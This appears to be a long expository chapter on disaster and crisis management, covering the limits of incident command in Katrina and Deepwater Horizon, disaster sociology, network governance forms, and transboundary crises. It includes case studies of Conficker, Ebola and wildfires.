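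The *federal coordinating officer*, William Lokey of FEMA, was the federal response commander under the national plan and was meant to form a unified command with his state counterpart. The *principal federal official* was supposed to observe events on the ground and report to the homeland security secretary, with no operational role. Michael Brown, the head of FEMA and the first to hold this post, largely rejected that definition and tried to bypass the secretary and work directly with the White House. His successor, Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard, built a separate command and made operational decisions without going through Lokey's office. The third command, Joint Task Force Katrina under Lieutenant General Russel Honoré, directed the active-duty military. It took requests from local governments without coordinating them with the other two. The Department of Defense holds that no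 civilian except the president and the defence secretary can command its forces, so it treats work for other agencies as a voluntary response to a request.

The clash between the first two roles was foreseeable, because a large federal exercise in April 2005, four months before the storm, had found confusion about them. The government eventually gave both roles to Allen, who replaced the federal coordinating officers in all three affected states. This ended a rivalry that the plan had made possible, but the military chain of command remained separate.

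Poor preparation made things worse. Louisiana brought in consultants to teach its officials the command system only after Hurricane Katrina had struck. Politicians and investigators later argued at length over who was to blame. Katrina is still weak evidence against unified command, because the responders never really established it.

### A national commander for an oil spill

Allen faced the problem again five years later. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and the damaged well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. On 1 May the government named Allen National Incident Commander. This time the response had a single, visible federal lead from an early stage. The law was also relatively favourable to him, because under the national plan for oil spills, federal officials direct the response and can give orders to the company responsible,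 which has to pay for the clean-up.

Allen's authority was still partial. BP, which was responsible for the well, belonged to the unified command. The oil industry had the vessels, remotely operated vehicles and engineers needed to close a well some 1,500 metres under water, and the government had nothing comparable. When critics demanded that he push BP aside, Allen asked what he was supposed to replace it with. He could order the company to act, but he depended on it for much of what he knew about the options. He also turned to government scientists, for example to estimate how much oil was escaping.

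He had less control over the states. Governors and local officials along the Gulf were used to hurricanes, in which the states lead and Washington supports them, and many resented a plan that put Washington in charge. Louisiana wanted to build long sand barriers offshore to catch the oil. Federal experts doubted that they would work in time, but under political pressure the government approved a large part of the project and made BP pay for it.

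Allen said he aimed for unity of effort because unity of command was not possible with so many independent governments and a private company involved. His appointment gave the public one person to listen to and federal agencies somewhere to take their disputes, but it did not give him the necessary expertise or authority over the governors.

### How far command can reach

An incident commander works with authority delegated by someone who already holds it. The U.S. Fire Administration, for example, tells incoming teams to get a signed delegation from the responsible official before they take on any part of an incident. But in a large disaster, one body closes the roads, another orders evacuations, a private utility restores the power and a charity runs shelters. Short of martial law, they have no common superior who could delegate authority over all of them.

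If this is right, command suits single operations within a disaster, such as fighting one fire or searching one collapsed building. Unified command and joint delegations extend it to a handful of agencies, but they take time to negotiate and can never include everyone. The whole response therefore has to run as a network, connected by liaison officers, joint information centres, coordination groups and shared expectations about who does what. More training in ICS would improve the separate operations but would not give anyone authority over the whole response.

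The argument fits Katrina and Deepwater Horizon well, but the cases in which command held fit it less neatly. At Oklahoma City and the Pentagon, the federal government had at least as good a legal claim to command as the local fire department, and a local fire officer was still able to take charge because the others agreed to it. Consent can evidently replace legal authority when the site is small, the main task is obvious, and the few organisations with a rival claim choose not to press it, though at Oklahoma City one of them also had an order from the attorney general. The Californian fires suggest a separate limit. Firefighters there broadly accepted the idea of a single command, but the central command fell behind because the fire moved faster than people could organise.

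A response can outgrow command by involving too many independent bodies or by moving too quickly, and a network is a more convincing remedy for the first problem than for the second. Network tools also have difficulty with scale. Agencies now commonly meet during large American disasters to share information and make joint decisions, and these meetings tend to become cumbersome as the incident grows more complex.

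Federal policy still centres on command. The FEMA Review Council, a panel appointed to reconsider the agency's role, recommended in May 2026 that the government keep the NIMS standards, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026), a summary for local special-purpose governments. The council also proposed adding volunteer and private-sector responders to a central database of qualifications. The database would help commanders find these responders but would not give anyone the authority to direct them.

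## Disaster sociology's critique of command and control

Most people who help in a disaster are neighbours, passers-by and workers from nearby businesses, who would never appear in such a database. Many start helping before any commander arrives. Sociologists have argued for decades that emergency plans misjudge these people, and that planners favour command partly because they expect the public to be unable to cope without it.

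### A model built for nuclear attack

*La Planificación de Emergencias en Comunidades* (1997), the Spanish edition of a 1994 article by the sociologist Russell Dynes, traces the command model in American emergency planning to the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950. Congress passed the act mainly to protect civilians from enemy attack, though local offices could also use the new organisation for floods and storms. The armed forces were shrinking after the Second World War, and the new civil agencies assumed that former soldiers were the best people to write emergency plans. When the threat of attack seemed to recede, many local officials turned to natural disasters but kept the military assumptions. Even after President Carter gathered several agencies into FEMA, the prospect of enemy attack was still more effective than natural disasters as an argument for funding from Congress.

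Dynes mainly objects to what the planners assumed about people. A military origin does not show that a model is wrong, and this history does not explain the design of the Incident Command System, which came from firefighting.

He sums up their thinking as chaos, command and control. On this view an emergency is a sharp break with normal life, in which people panic, freeze or steal, emergency workers run home to their families, and civilian organisations are too fragile to cope. Order must therefore come from outside, preferably from the military or an organisation like it. Planners who think this way write at length about who may give orders to whom. They put more effort into issuing official instructions than into finding out what has happened, and they regard people who act without instructions as a nuisance.

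Planners who favour command and control also tend to assume that an emergency is as easy to recognise as an air raid. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Many people assumed that the plant's staff had known at once and kept quiet, and some later explanations blamed the operators for missing a gauge that a tag had covered. Dynes answers that a gauge only supplies information, which somebody still has to interpret. People usually read odd signals as normal until they look back.

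### The problem-solving model

In place of chaos, command and control, Dynes proposes continuity, coordination and cooperation.

| | Military model | Problem-solving model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of an emergency | Social order breaks down | A working society faces new and urgent problems |
| The public and local bodies | Weak and unreliable | Able to make sensible decisions |
| Authority | A special structure for the emergency | Existing authority, which shifts as problems change |
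| Decisions | Centralised | Spread among many bodies |
| Improvisation | A sign of poor planning | A normal part of the response |

*Continuity* means that how people acted before an emergency is the best guide to how they will act during it. Warnings should therefore use words residents already know, and evacuation routes should follow the roads they normally drive. *Coordination* comes from rehearsals, personal contacts and shared operations centres. Dynes thinks specifying every line of authority in advance is a waste of time, because nobody can predict the exact pattern. *Cooperation* is based on the observation that disasters produce more willing helpers than there are jobs for them.

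Dynes also separates the problems a disaster creates from those the response creates. The deaths and injuries an earthquake causes differ each time, but any large response has to pass on information, mobilise people and match rescuers with hospitals. Planners can prepare for this work without knowing which disaster is coming, so he would have them concentrate on it and leave the details to improvisation.

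After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the head of the Mississippi National Guard, Harold Cross, used much the same method. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of the House of Representatives' Select Bipartisan Committee, reports that he first asked for help through personal relationships with his counterparts in other states, and that in most cases the paperwork came after the troops. The first Alabama units arrived the day after the storm struck, and 36 states eventually sent 11,839 people. A compact between the states already provided the legal basis. Each unit kept its own chain of command, so coordination between organisations coexisted with hierarchy inside them.

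Dynes's model handles conflict poorly. Rehearsals and personal contacts make agreement more likely, but they do not settle which of two collapsed buildings gets the only crane. His contrast with a "military" model also exaggerates the advantage of his own, since armed forces often delegate decisions too.

### What field researchers found

The research behind this critique began with the same fear of nuclear war. Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski (2006) recount in *Metaphors Matter* that federal agencies paid social scientists to study disasters in the late 1940s and early 1950s because the agencies wanted to know whether Americans would panic after an attack. In 1963 Dynes and Enrico Quarantelli helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University, which sent teams to disasters soon after they happened. The centre later counted 301 field studies, including 145 of responses to natural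 and technological disasters. Civil defence officials kept paying for work that contradicted their own plans. Dynes and Quarantelli's *A Perspective on Disaster Planning*, a 1972 report for the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, discusses weaknesses in typical disaster plans.

By the 1960s researchers had concluded that panic was not a significant problem in disasters. Quarantelli had defined it in 1954 as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight that ignores other people and reason. This strict definition partly explains the finding. Somebody who drives away from a damaged reactor before the authorities advise it may be frightened, but is not panicking in Quarantelli's sense. Tierney and colleagues describe such departures, and surges of calls for information, as ordinary responses to uncertainty. Even reasonable responses can block roads and overload telephone lines, so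 planners cannot dismiss them.

The evidence on emergency workers is similar. Dynes reports a study of 443 people with emergency jobs in four types of disaster, none of whom abandoned their post for their family. Even if they had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7 per cent. But the rate depends on conditions. After Hurricane Katrina flooded much of New Orleans, the city's police department dismissed dozens of officers for leaving their posts.

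Looting after American disasters is also rare, according to Tierney and colleagues, and usually involves isolated people who act in secret, whereas looters in riots act openly and their neighbours may approve. The best-known exception among disasters is St Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. Quarantelli investigated why people looted there and not in other places Hugo hit. The storm had destroyed most buildings and disabled the government, and residents did not know when help would come. The island also had high crime and sharp class and racial divisions before the storm, so even this case fits the principle of continuity to some extent.

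Local people do much of the early search and rescue because they are already there. After the Mexico City earthquake of September 1985, Quarantelli and Dynes's team surveyed a probability sample of residents and estimated that about two million people had volunteered within two weeks. Nearly half said they had worked for four days or more, which comes to almost four million days of work from that half alone. These figures rely on people's reports of their own good deeds. According to FEMA's training course for community volunteers, untrained helpers in Mexico City rescued 800 people, and 100 helpers died in the attempt.

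### Four kinds of responding group

The centre's researchers classified responding groups by two questions. Is the group doing its usual work, and did its structure exist before the disaster?

| | Existing structure | New structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual tasks** | *Established*: police who direct traffic around the damage | *Expanding*: a Red Cross branch that runs shelters with hundreds of new volunteers |
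| **Unusual tasks** | *Extending*: a building firm that clears rubble with its cranes | *Emergent*: neighbours who form a search party |

A command system can deal easily with established organisations, which have ranks, radios and legal duties. An expanding organisation has a permanent core that can send someone to the command post. An extending organisation has managers, but they may never have met the fire chief. An emergent group forms during the disaster among people with no prior organisation. It may have no name or leader, and its members can go home whenever they like. A commander who insists on authority over such a group will probably either waste its labour or spend hours trying to register it. Telling the group which streets nobody has searched and lending it tools often takes less effort.

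Helpers, messages and supplies also pour into a disaster area from outside, which sociologists call convergence. Lowe and Fothergill's *A Need to Help* (2003) describes how volunteers overwhelmed the service organisations in New York after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attack site was also a crime scene, which made it harder to identify and screen people. Convergence is therefore an awkward case for critics of command and control, because the public's generosity itself creates a need for someone to control access.

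### Who coordinated at the World Trade Center

Radio records from the same attack show more precisely who coordinates when a disaster strikes. The archives of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the World Trade Center, contain the radio traffic of 17 organisational units. Several studies have mapped who spoke to whom, including *Modeling Complex Interactions in a Disrupted Environment* (Renshaw, Livas and colleagues, 2022). Some units specialised in emergency response and others did not, but their networks were alike in most respects. According to *Radio Communication Networks in the World Trade Center Disaster*, each consisted largely of tree-like clusters around a few busy hubs.

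*Emergent Coordinators in the World Trade Center Disaster* (Petrescu-Prahova and Butts, 2008) examined whether these hubs were people whose formal position required them to coordinate or people who took on the work that morning. The great majority had no formal coordinating position, according to *Emergent Coordination in the World Trade Center Disaster*, another version of the study. But in units that had people in formal coordinating roles, those people were substantially more likely to become hubs.

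These findings are compatible because few people hold formal roles. Suppose a unit of 42 people has two dispatchers, and one dispatcher and four of the other 40 people become hubs. Four of the five hubs are then emergent, even though 50 per cent of the dispatchers became hubs and only 10 per cent of the others did.

The study supports Dynes on improvisation, but it also gives planners a reason to appoint coordinators in advance. Radio traffic ran through a few people, most of whom had no official authority to coordinate. In simulations based on the same records, removing hubs or formal coordinators was especially damaging. Every organisation adapted, though the emergency specialists were slower to do so. The researchers measured who talked to whom, so the study doesn't show whether the people at the centre had good judgement or whether the response would have gone better with more formal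 coordinators.

### False reports after Katrina

In the first days after Katrina, newspapers and television reported armed gangs, child rape and multiple murders in the Superdome, the stadium where thousands of people had taken shelter. The stories about the Superdome later proved groundless. According to WORLD's *Fatal flaws*, New Orleans's coroner, Frank Minyard, said he had seen only seven gunshot victims in the week of the hurricane.

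The reports changed what responders did. Tierney and colleagues point out that Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, had put search and rescue first. Within three days of the storm, she and the mayor ordered officers to pursue lawbreakers instead. According to NBC News' *Highlights of House report on Katrina*, stories that people had shot at rescue helicopters frightened off truck drivers carrying supplies, although nobody found a bullet hole in the aircraft. At least 1,000 FEMA workers due in the city on 31 August were turned back because of security fears. The Select Bipartisan Committee concluded that rumours and unchecked press reports, at times fuelled by top officials, had delayed and disrupted the response. Officials struggled to check or correct the stories because communications were down.

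Some of the disorder was real. The committee found lawlessness and violence, and said that the police department had lost almost all effectiveness. Tierney and colleagues, who wrote within months of the storm, admitted that nobody had solid data on how much looting there was. Some of the disorder was also useful. Gregory Henderson, a pathologist, raided pharmacies with the help of police officers and used the medicines to set up clinics in hotels. When Gallup interviewed 602 survivors a year later, 52 per cent said that someone had given them extraordinary help and that nobody had victimised them. Only 7 per cent said that they had been victimised and had received no such help.

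False reports also mislead people who make their own decisions, such as truck drivers, so command alone does not explain the damage. But centralisation makes the mistake larger. A driver who believes a rumour withholds one load, while a governor and a mayor who believe it can take a whole police force off rescue work.

### The case against the Incident Command System, and the reply

In 1990 Wenger, Quarantelli and Dynes applied this criticism to the Incident Command System, which they saw as a fire-service tool that dealt poorly with volunteers and with relief bodies outside the emergency services. Thomas Drabek and David McEntire, who reviewed the research on emergent behaviour in the early 2000s, likewise preferred looser coordination to command. In 2006 William Waugh and Gregory Streib argued that emergency management depends on collaboration between bodies that share responsibility. Leaders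 in that setting, they wrote, get their influence more from good strategy and a compelling vision than from rank. Buck and colleagues were milder, calling the Incident Command System a partial solution.

Defenders of command and control reply that the critics overlook urgency. Moynihan accepts that a crisis needs more skills than any one hierarchy has, but argues that it also needs fast, decisive and coordinated action, which hierarchies are good at. Much of the criticism applies better to old civil defence plans than to a system in which crews can improvise and authority can shift. The Select Bipartisan Committee complained that in Katrina, "because everybody was in charge, nobody was in charge", but it also blamed inflexible procedures and officials who seemed to be waiting for a disaster that fitted their plans.

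The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Dynes agrees that specialised emergency organisations stay at the centre of the response, and few defenders of command believe that neighbours should wait for permission to dig for survivors. The critics have better evidence on how the public behaves, but the defenders have the better argument about scarce equipment, though it rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

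### Disasters that people can see

Most of this research concerns localised storms, earthquakes, fires and explosions. Quarantelli (1994), in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, saw no significant difference between how people behave in natural and technological disasters, but considered the evidence stronger for developed countries than for developing ones.

The findings on panic probably apply more widely, with one important exception. Evidence that people rarely lose their self-control offers little reassurance when the danger comes from many reasonable decisions made at once. In a bank run, for example, each customer may act calmly and sensibly by withdrawing money, but together they can still destroy the bank.

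Spontaneous rescue depends much more on the setting. A neighbour can see a collapsed house, walk to it and lift a beam. If a faulty or hijacked AI system were disrupting hospitals or payments in several countries, most bystanders could not see the cause, and amateur repairs might destroy evidence that investigators needed. Outsiders with the right skills would also need permission to enter a company's systems. Emergent groups could still form, but probably among engineers and security researchers who already knew one another. The World Trade Center records are a better guide to such groups than the search parties of Mexico City.

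An emergency of this kind is also harder to recognise. Everyone in a city feels an earthquake, but the public near Three Mile Island had to learn from others that anything was wrong. When the people at risk cannot see the danger, somebody with access to the technical facts has to warn them before they can organise themselves.

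## Three ways to govern a network of responders

In November 2008 a computer worm called Conficker began to infect Windows machines whose owners had not installed a recent security update. Engineers at Microsoft, antivirus firms, universities and the companies that run internet domains started to fight it together. Nobody had ordered them to, and none could give orders to the rest. Such a group still has to decide who speaks for it, who does which job and how to settle disagreements. *Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) describes three ways to do this.

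Under *shared governance*, the members run the network themselves on roughly equal terms, through meetings or informal contact. In the *lead organisation* form, one member with enough resources and standing coordinates the others and makes the network's main decisions, while also doing operational work. A *network administrative organisation* is a separate body whose only task is to coordinate the network. It may be one facilitator, or an office with a director, staff and a board. The members may choose a lead or create an administrative body, or a government or funder may impose one.

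The three forms concern decisions about the network as a whole. Two hospitals that transfer patients to each other will deal with one another directly whichever form the network uses.

### When each form should work

Provan and Kenis argue that no form is best everywhere, and that the right choice depends on four conditions.

| Form | Spread of trust | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for network-level skills |
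|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Most members trust one another | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Little trust between members, most of it centred on the lead | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Network administrative organisation | Moderate, and members monitor the administrative body | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

They expect shared governance to work best with fewer than six to eight members. Eight organisations form 28 pairs and 20 form 190, so meetings of all the members soon take up everyone's time. Network-level skills are those the network needs as a whole, such as settling conflicts, checking quality, raising money and dealing with governments. Members may lack them because their own work doesn't require them. Trust is a separate condition from agreement on goals because it comes from reputation and past dealings, so two rival charities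 may want the same thing and still distrust each other.

In a large disaster, the conditions in the table favour different forms. Many organisations take part and coordinating them takes a lot of skill, which favours an administrative organisation. But the responders are often strangers to each other, which favours a lead organisation. Provan and Kenis say a form is less likely to work the more conditions it fails to match and the larger the mismatches, but they don't say which condition matters most.

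The evidence doesn't settle this either. *Modes of network governance revisited* (van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 1,357 articles that cite the original paper and kept 184 empirical studies. Only six considered all four conditions, and their results were mixed. Many real networks combined the forms. The reviewers, who include one of the theory's two inventors, conclude that researchers have yet to verify any of its propositions. The most common setting was health and social services, where networks have much longer to stabilise than in a disaster response.

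### Three tensions

Provan and Kenis identify three tensions that managers face under every form of governance. One is between efficiency and inclusion, because consulting everyone builds commitment but takes time. Shared governance leans towards inclusion, but once the early enthusiasm fades, members tend to burn out and leave most of the work to a few. A lead organisation is faster, but the other members may lose interest, or the lead may put its own needs first. An administrative organisation also leans towards efficiency, though less strongly, and members may come to resent it as bureaucratic.

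A network also needs two kinds of legitimacy. Its members must believe that working together is worthwhile (internal legitimacy), and funders, governments and the public must accept the network as something they can deal with (external legitimacy). Shared governance is better at building internal legitimacy, while a lead organisation is better at building external legitimacy because outsiders already know it. Provan and Kenis expect an administrative organisation to attend to one kind at a time, and to turn to the other only after neglecting it has caused trouble.

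The third tension is between flexibility and stability. A network run by its members as equals can admit new members and change tasks quickly, whereas the two centralised forms give members time to learn each other's strengths. Responders need flexibility during a disaster and stability between disasters, when they train together.

### Equals against a computer worm

The Conficker Working Group had no official sponsor or formal structure, so it comes close to shared governance. Machines infected with the Conficker worm tried to contact 250 internet domains a day for new instructions. The domains looked random, but the group could work out the list and register or block them before the worm's author could use them. In February 2009 the author released a new version that reached nearly a million of the infected machines. From 1 April these would generate 50,000 domains a day, and the group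 had less than three weeks to win cooperation in more than 100 countries. It blocked most of the domains.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study paid for by the US Department of Homeland Security, gives much of the credit to ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, and to the national registries. Nobody else could have blocked domains on that scale. The group's members worked as equals, but they depended on a few who had power over their part of the system. ICANN's review (2010) describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year.

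The group's main failure was that millions of machines stayed infected. Blocking domains needed agreement among technical bodies that could act at once, whereas cleaning the machines meant reaching internet providers and millions of owners, some of whom ran pirated copies of Windows that could not get the update. Some members doubted that anyone could have cleaned them all. Members also suffered burn-out, and volunteers were hard to hold to account. Members recommended hiring two or three staff, in effect a small network administrative organisation, to direct the volunteers and track priorities. They also wanted both a leadership team with formal procedures and a consensus model without hierarchy, so they had evidently not resolved the tension between efficiency and inclusion.

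The Rendon Group interviewed only 15 people, all members, who naturally thought the blocking had worked. Nobody knew what the worm's author intended, so it is unclear how much damage the blocking prevented.

### A lead organisation that turned help away

After Hurricane Katrina, FEMA was close to being a lead organisation. It was supposed to coordinate federal help, and also had its own people and supplies in the field. It turned away Wal-Mart trucks loaded with water, refused entry to civilian helicopters that hospitals had called in, and declined Amtrak's offer of trains for the evacuation. FEMA also replaced hospital patients' wristbands with its own tags, and staff lost track of where their patients had gone.

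*The dynamics of power in disaster response networks* (Boersma, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) explains such episodes with two terms from the sociologist Manuel Castells. *Programming* means setting a network's goals and rules and deciding who may belong. *Switching* means connecting separate networks so that they can pool resources for a shared goal. FEMA programmed the official response so tightly that it blocked many of these connections, but others made them anyway. Wal-Mart used its own supply chain and local stores to bring in food and water, and Coast Guard commanders, who had expected communications to fail, made their own decisions. Switching can therefore give power to people whom the official network leaves out.

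By the time Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, FEMA had adopted a policy of working with the whole community. It helped find hospitals that could take evacuated patients, while hospital ambulance services arranged many of the transfers directly with each other. Activists from the Occupy Wall Street protests also organised relief, including a makeshift clinic, and reached some of the worst-hit places days before FEMA officials did. Boersma and colleagues judge that this response was more inclusive and adaptable but took more resources to coordinate. FEMA still had trouble reaching the people most in need.

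This comparison rests on two cases, which Boersma and colleagues put together from earlier accounts. The storms differed greatly. Sandy killed at least 53 people in New York, a small fraction of Katrina's toll, so the change of policy may explain only part of the difference between the two cases. Someone has to control access to a disaster area, as the crowds of volunteers in New York in 2001 showed, but FEMA's mistake in 2005 was to refuse help that it could not replace. The contrast with Sandy suggests that a lead organisation need not refuse such help, though it always has the power to do so.

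### A separate body for the Ebola epidemic

In September 2014 Ebola was spreading through West Africa faster than the World Health Organization (WHO) and other responders could contain it. The UN General Assembly created a special mission, UNMEER, headquartered in Ghana. UNMEER was to facilitate the work of UN agencies and charities on the ground, which makes it roughly a network administrative organisation. A month after its creation, the agencies met in Accra and agreed who would lead each part of the response, a delay that is workable in an epidemic but would be too long in a wildfire.

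The mission's external legitimacy was strong. Donors had given $155 million for the Ebola response by September 2014 and $5.1 billion by the following January. Global Observatory's *Reimagining Crisis Response* (2017) attributes part of this increase to the mission's high-profile launch, though the epidemic was also getting worse. The mission did less well among the responders. According to the United Nations' Ebola website, an expert panel concluded that the mission had raised political and financial support but was "less successful in coordinating the effort in affected countries".

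A review by the United Nations (2016), which used 175 interviews, suggests two reasons. The original plan gave the mission a senior WHO official as deputy head, but the agencies settled on a WHO representative who travelled around the region. The mission therefore lacked constant medical leadership early on, and the UN's special envoy on Ebola often had to provide it. Agencies were also confused about whether the mission was meant only to stop the outbreak or also to restore essential services and protect neighbouring countries. The mission had neither the money nor the experts for the wider job.

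It is not clear that the existing humanitarian system would have done better than the mission, which some critics call an unnecessary stopgap that bypassed that system and WHO. The heads of the main humanitarian agencies had debated whether they were best placed to respond, and never gave Ebola their highest emergency rating. The case fits Provan and Kenis's prediction that an administrative organisation will secure one kind of legitimacy first and struggle with the other. It also suggests that a body created to coordinate needs expertise in the problem as well as in coordination.

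### How to classify the Incident Command System

Moynihan regards the Incident Command System as close to a network administrative organisation, since it gives independent agencies a ready-made structure to work in. Nowell and colleagues disagree, at least about wildfires. In a large fire, the agency that owns the burning land often hires an *incident management team*, a trained commander with deputies and section chiefs. This team commands the firefighting and is also expected to help coordinate evacuations, road closures and shelters, which other bodies control. Nowell and colleagues class the team as a lead organisation because it has operational work of its own. Crews under the commander belong to a hierarchy, and on this view are not separate members of the network.

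The label affects what one expects of the team. A network administrative organisation usually has a mandate to govern the network. The fire team's mandate comes from the landowners who hired it and covers only their part of the incident. The team also has its own interests. If a single road leads out of a valley, fire engines may need one lane to get in while the sheriff wants both for the evacuation. A body with no operation of its own could judge between them, but the fire commander is a party to the dispute.

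However, Nowell and colleagues point out that people who do operational work have more credibility with other responders and understand the work better. If they are right about the team's position, adding coordinators would not remove the conflict of interest. Local officials would need a share in the central decisions, or someone else would have to settle disputes that involve the team.

The two sides partly studied different things. Moynihan compared six crises of several kinds, whereas Nowell and colleagues studied wildfires, which responders fight. In a hurricane, which responders cannot fight, a team that mainly coordinates other agencies would be closer to Moynihan's description.

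### The network that experienced commanders want

Nowell and colleagues also asked what a good response network should look like. They surveyed 25 incident commanders and deputies of the highest US grade, which typically takes 25 to 30 years to reach. Each received a grid of the typical participants in a large wildfire, such as the sheriff, the Red Cross and the team's own officers, and marked who should be in active communication with whom for the response to work. The researchers kept a link only if at least 75 per cent of respondents (19 of the 25) had marked it. A year later, they checked the result with commanders at a second workshop.

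They then measured the density and centralisation of the resulting network. *Density* is the share of all possible links that exist. *Centralisation*, a score like the one Ku and colleagues calculated for South Korea's MERS response, is 0 where everyone has the same number of links and 1 where everyone else is linked only to a single hub. Three imaginary networks of ten organisations show the difference.

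| Network | Links, out of 45 possible | Density | Centralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hub linked to nine others | 9 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 45 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Four core members all linked to each other, and six outsiders with one link each, shared as evenly as possible among the core | 12 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

The commanders' network had a density of 0.14, so about one in seven possible links existed. Its centralisation was 0.51, roughly halfway between a network where everyone is equally connected and one with a single hub. The incident commander had the most links, with 22 compared with an average of 5.5.

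The third measure is how closely the network resembles a pure core–periphery structure, dense in the centre and sparse at the edge. The correlation with this ideal was 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match. The core had ten members, eight from the incident management team and two local officials from the national forest where the imagined fire started. The match was only moderate because the outsiders also formed clusters by function, for instance around emergency services or local government. Links within these clusters give information another route if the core fails.

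Nowell and colleagues propose that this shape works better than a single hub or a web in which everyone talks to everyone. They also propose that an outside team should have local people in the core, and that the core should grow with the incident's complexity until it becomes unwieldy and has to split.

However, the study mapped what commanders believe and did not test whether real networks of this shape save more homes or lives. The commanders had spent their careers in the Incident Command System and, as might be expected, put themselves in the middle. County emergency managers might draw a different picture. The low density also depends partly on the 75 per cent rule, since a lower threshold could only have added links. Several organisations ended up with no links under this rule, which is a practical problem because it shows that the commanders could not agree on whom those organisations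 should talk to.

### Who gets a voice

An organisation outside the core of the response network may still own the land that is burning. In *Pathways of Representation in Network Governance*, Steelman, Nowell and colleagues (2021) examined ten wildfires from 2017 that each affected many jurisdictions. They doubt that Provan and Kenis's forms describe such responses well, because several arrangements operate at once in different parts of the network and the membership keeps changing. The formal structure differed from fire to fire, and two fires had only informal coordination.

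The researchers interviewed 68 people, mostly managers of land that had burned or been in serious danger, from federal agencies to private companies. They chose people for their stake in the land, whether or not they had a role in the response, so the sample included some who had been left out of it. They then compared how people took part with whether they felt they had a say.

| How the interviewee's organisation took part | Interviewees | Felt consistently that they had a voice |
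|---|---|---|
| Joint delegation to one commander | 2 | 2 |
| Unified command | 12 | 7 |
| A mixture of joint delegation and unified command | 21 | 13 |
| Informal contact only | 33 | 10 |

Of the 35 with a formal place, 22 (63 per cent) felt heard, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The formal place may not explain the whole gap, since organisations with more legal power may find it easier both to get a formal place and to make others listen. The study also measured how people felt about the response, which may not match how well it worked, since a landowner may feel ignored by a team that is saving their forest.

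Some people gained a voice without a formal place. Thirteen interviewees used existing relationships or turned up at the command post, went to the daily briefings and collected phone numbers. One county's fire chiefs, who feared that a fire would cross the county line, sent their own commanders next door without waiting for an invitation. These informal approaches worked when the incident commander was open to them. On another fire, a federal official set up his laptop in the commander's trailer but was invited to only one planning meeting. Informal access is a poor substitute for a formal place because it depends heavily on personalities.

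A formal place in the command did not guarantee influence either. Ten people said that what they had agreed at the top did not reach the crews, and one of them noted that the command post is typically 45 minutes to an hour from the fire. Six others were unsure of their role or felt that their partners discounted their views, especially when one team handed over to another. When a local fire chief in a unified command offered the incoming team his maps of everything in the fire's path, the team said it would let him know if it needed anything.

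## What a crisis that crosses borders and sectors requires

The land managers on those wildfires could at least see where the fire was and find out who owned the ground. In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull blew ash across Europe, and much of the continent's airspace closed for about six days. Each country controlled its own airspace, so nobody could open or close all of it. The standing advice to pilots was to avoid ash altogether, so nobody had settled how much of it a jet engine could safely take in. A commander at the volcano could not have reopened the airspace or set a safe limit for ash. Flights resumed widely once regulators and engine makers agreed on one.

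### No single site and no single owner

A transboundary crisis crosses geographic, legal or policy-sector borders, so no single body has authority over all of it. *Managing transboundary crises* (Ansell, Boin and Keller, 2010) distinguishes three kinds of boundary. A crisis crosses *political* boundaries when several governments have to respond, whether they are neighbours or different levels of one state. It crosses *functional* boundaries when it spreads between sectors, as when a power cut stops water pumps and card payments. It crosses *time* boundaries when it has no clear beginning or end, as when volcanic ash can return for as long as the volcano is active. According to *Understanding Transboundary Crisis Management* (Boin, Cadar and Donnelley, 2015), the more boundaries a crisis crosses, the harder it is to manage.

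Boin (2018), in *The Transboundary Crisis*, lists five traits of transboundary crises. They affect several domains and have no "Ground Zero" to organise around. They develop slowly, often unnoticed, and then escalate fast. Even basic facts are hard to establish while they last. Many bodies share responsibility, but it is unclear who is responsible for what. There are no ready-made solutions. *Contingency Planning and Early Crisis Management*, a 2021 study of Italy, finds all five in the COVID-19 pandemic.

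These traits undermine ordinary emergency plans at the first step. Under the Incident Command System, the first qualified responder at the scene takes command, but a crisis of this kind may have no scene. One ministry can also see the event as a shortage while another sees it as a public order problem, so both may follow their plans correctly and still work against each other.

Boin uses two older books, Barry Turner's *Man-made Disasters* and Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, to explain the growth of such crises. Companies and governments connect complex systems to make them faster and cheaper, and the same connections carry failures from one system to the next. He lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that speed this up.

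### The four building blocks

Ansell and colleagues propose four mechanisms for responding across boundaries, which they draw from past crises.

*Distributed sensemaking* means that organisations with different information, and often different ideas of what the problem is, combine what they know into one working account. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) linked eleven laboratories that compared results daily, and within a month WHO confirmed that a previously unknown coronavirus was the cause. The method depends on members reporting what they know, and Chinese officials had known of unusual pneumonia cases for weeks before they told WHO. It can also fail when reports arrive. The US Homeland Security Operations Center, which opened in 2004, had a huge budget and hundreds of specialists, yet after Hurricane Katrina the federal authorities took more than 24 hours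 to understand that New Orleans was under water. Boin blames the specialists' inability to turn operational reports into information that leaders could use.

*Networked coordination* consists of the rules and relationships that let independent organisations act together, in any of Provan and Kenis's three forms. In the European electricity grid, national operators have common technical rules, bilateral agreements and joint crisis centres. But in the winter crises of 2016 and 2017, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Transboundary crisis management in the European Union*, Bulgaria stopped exchanging electricity with its neighbours and France seems to have reduced foreign access. Politicians at the time had no way to coordinate as the operators did. Technical experts can settle only the questions that governments leave to them, and cutting off a neighbour is ultimately a political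 decision.

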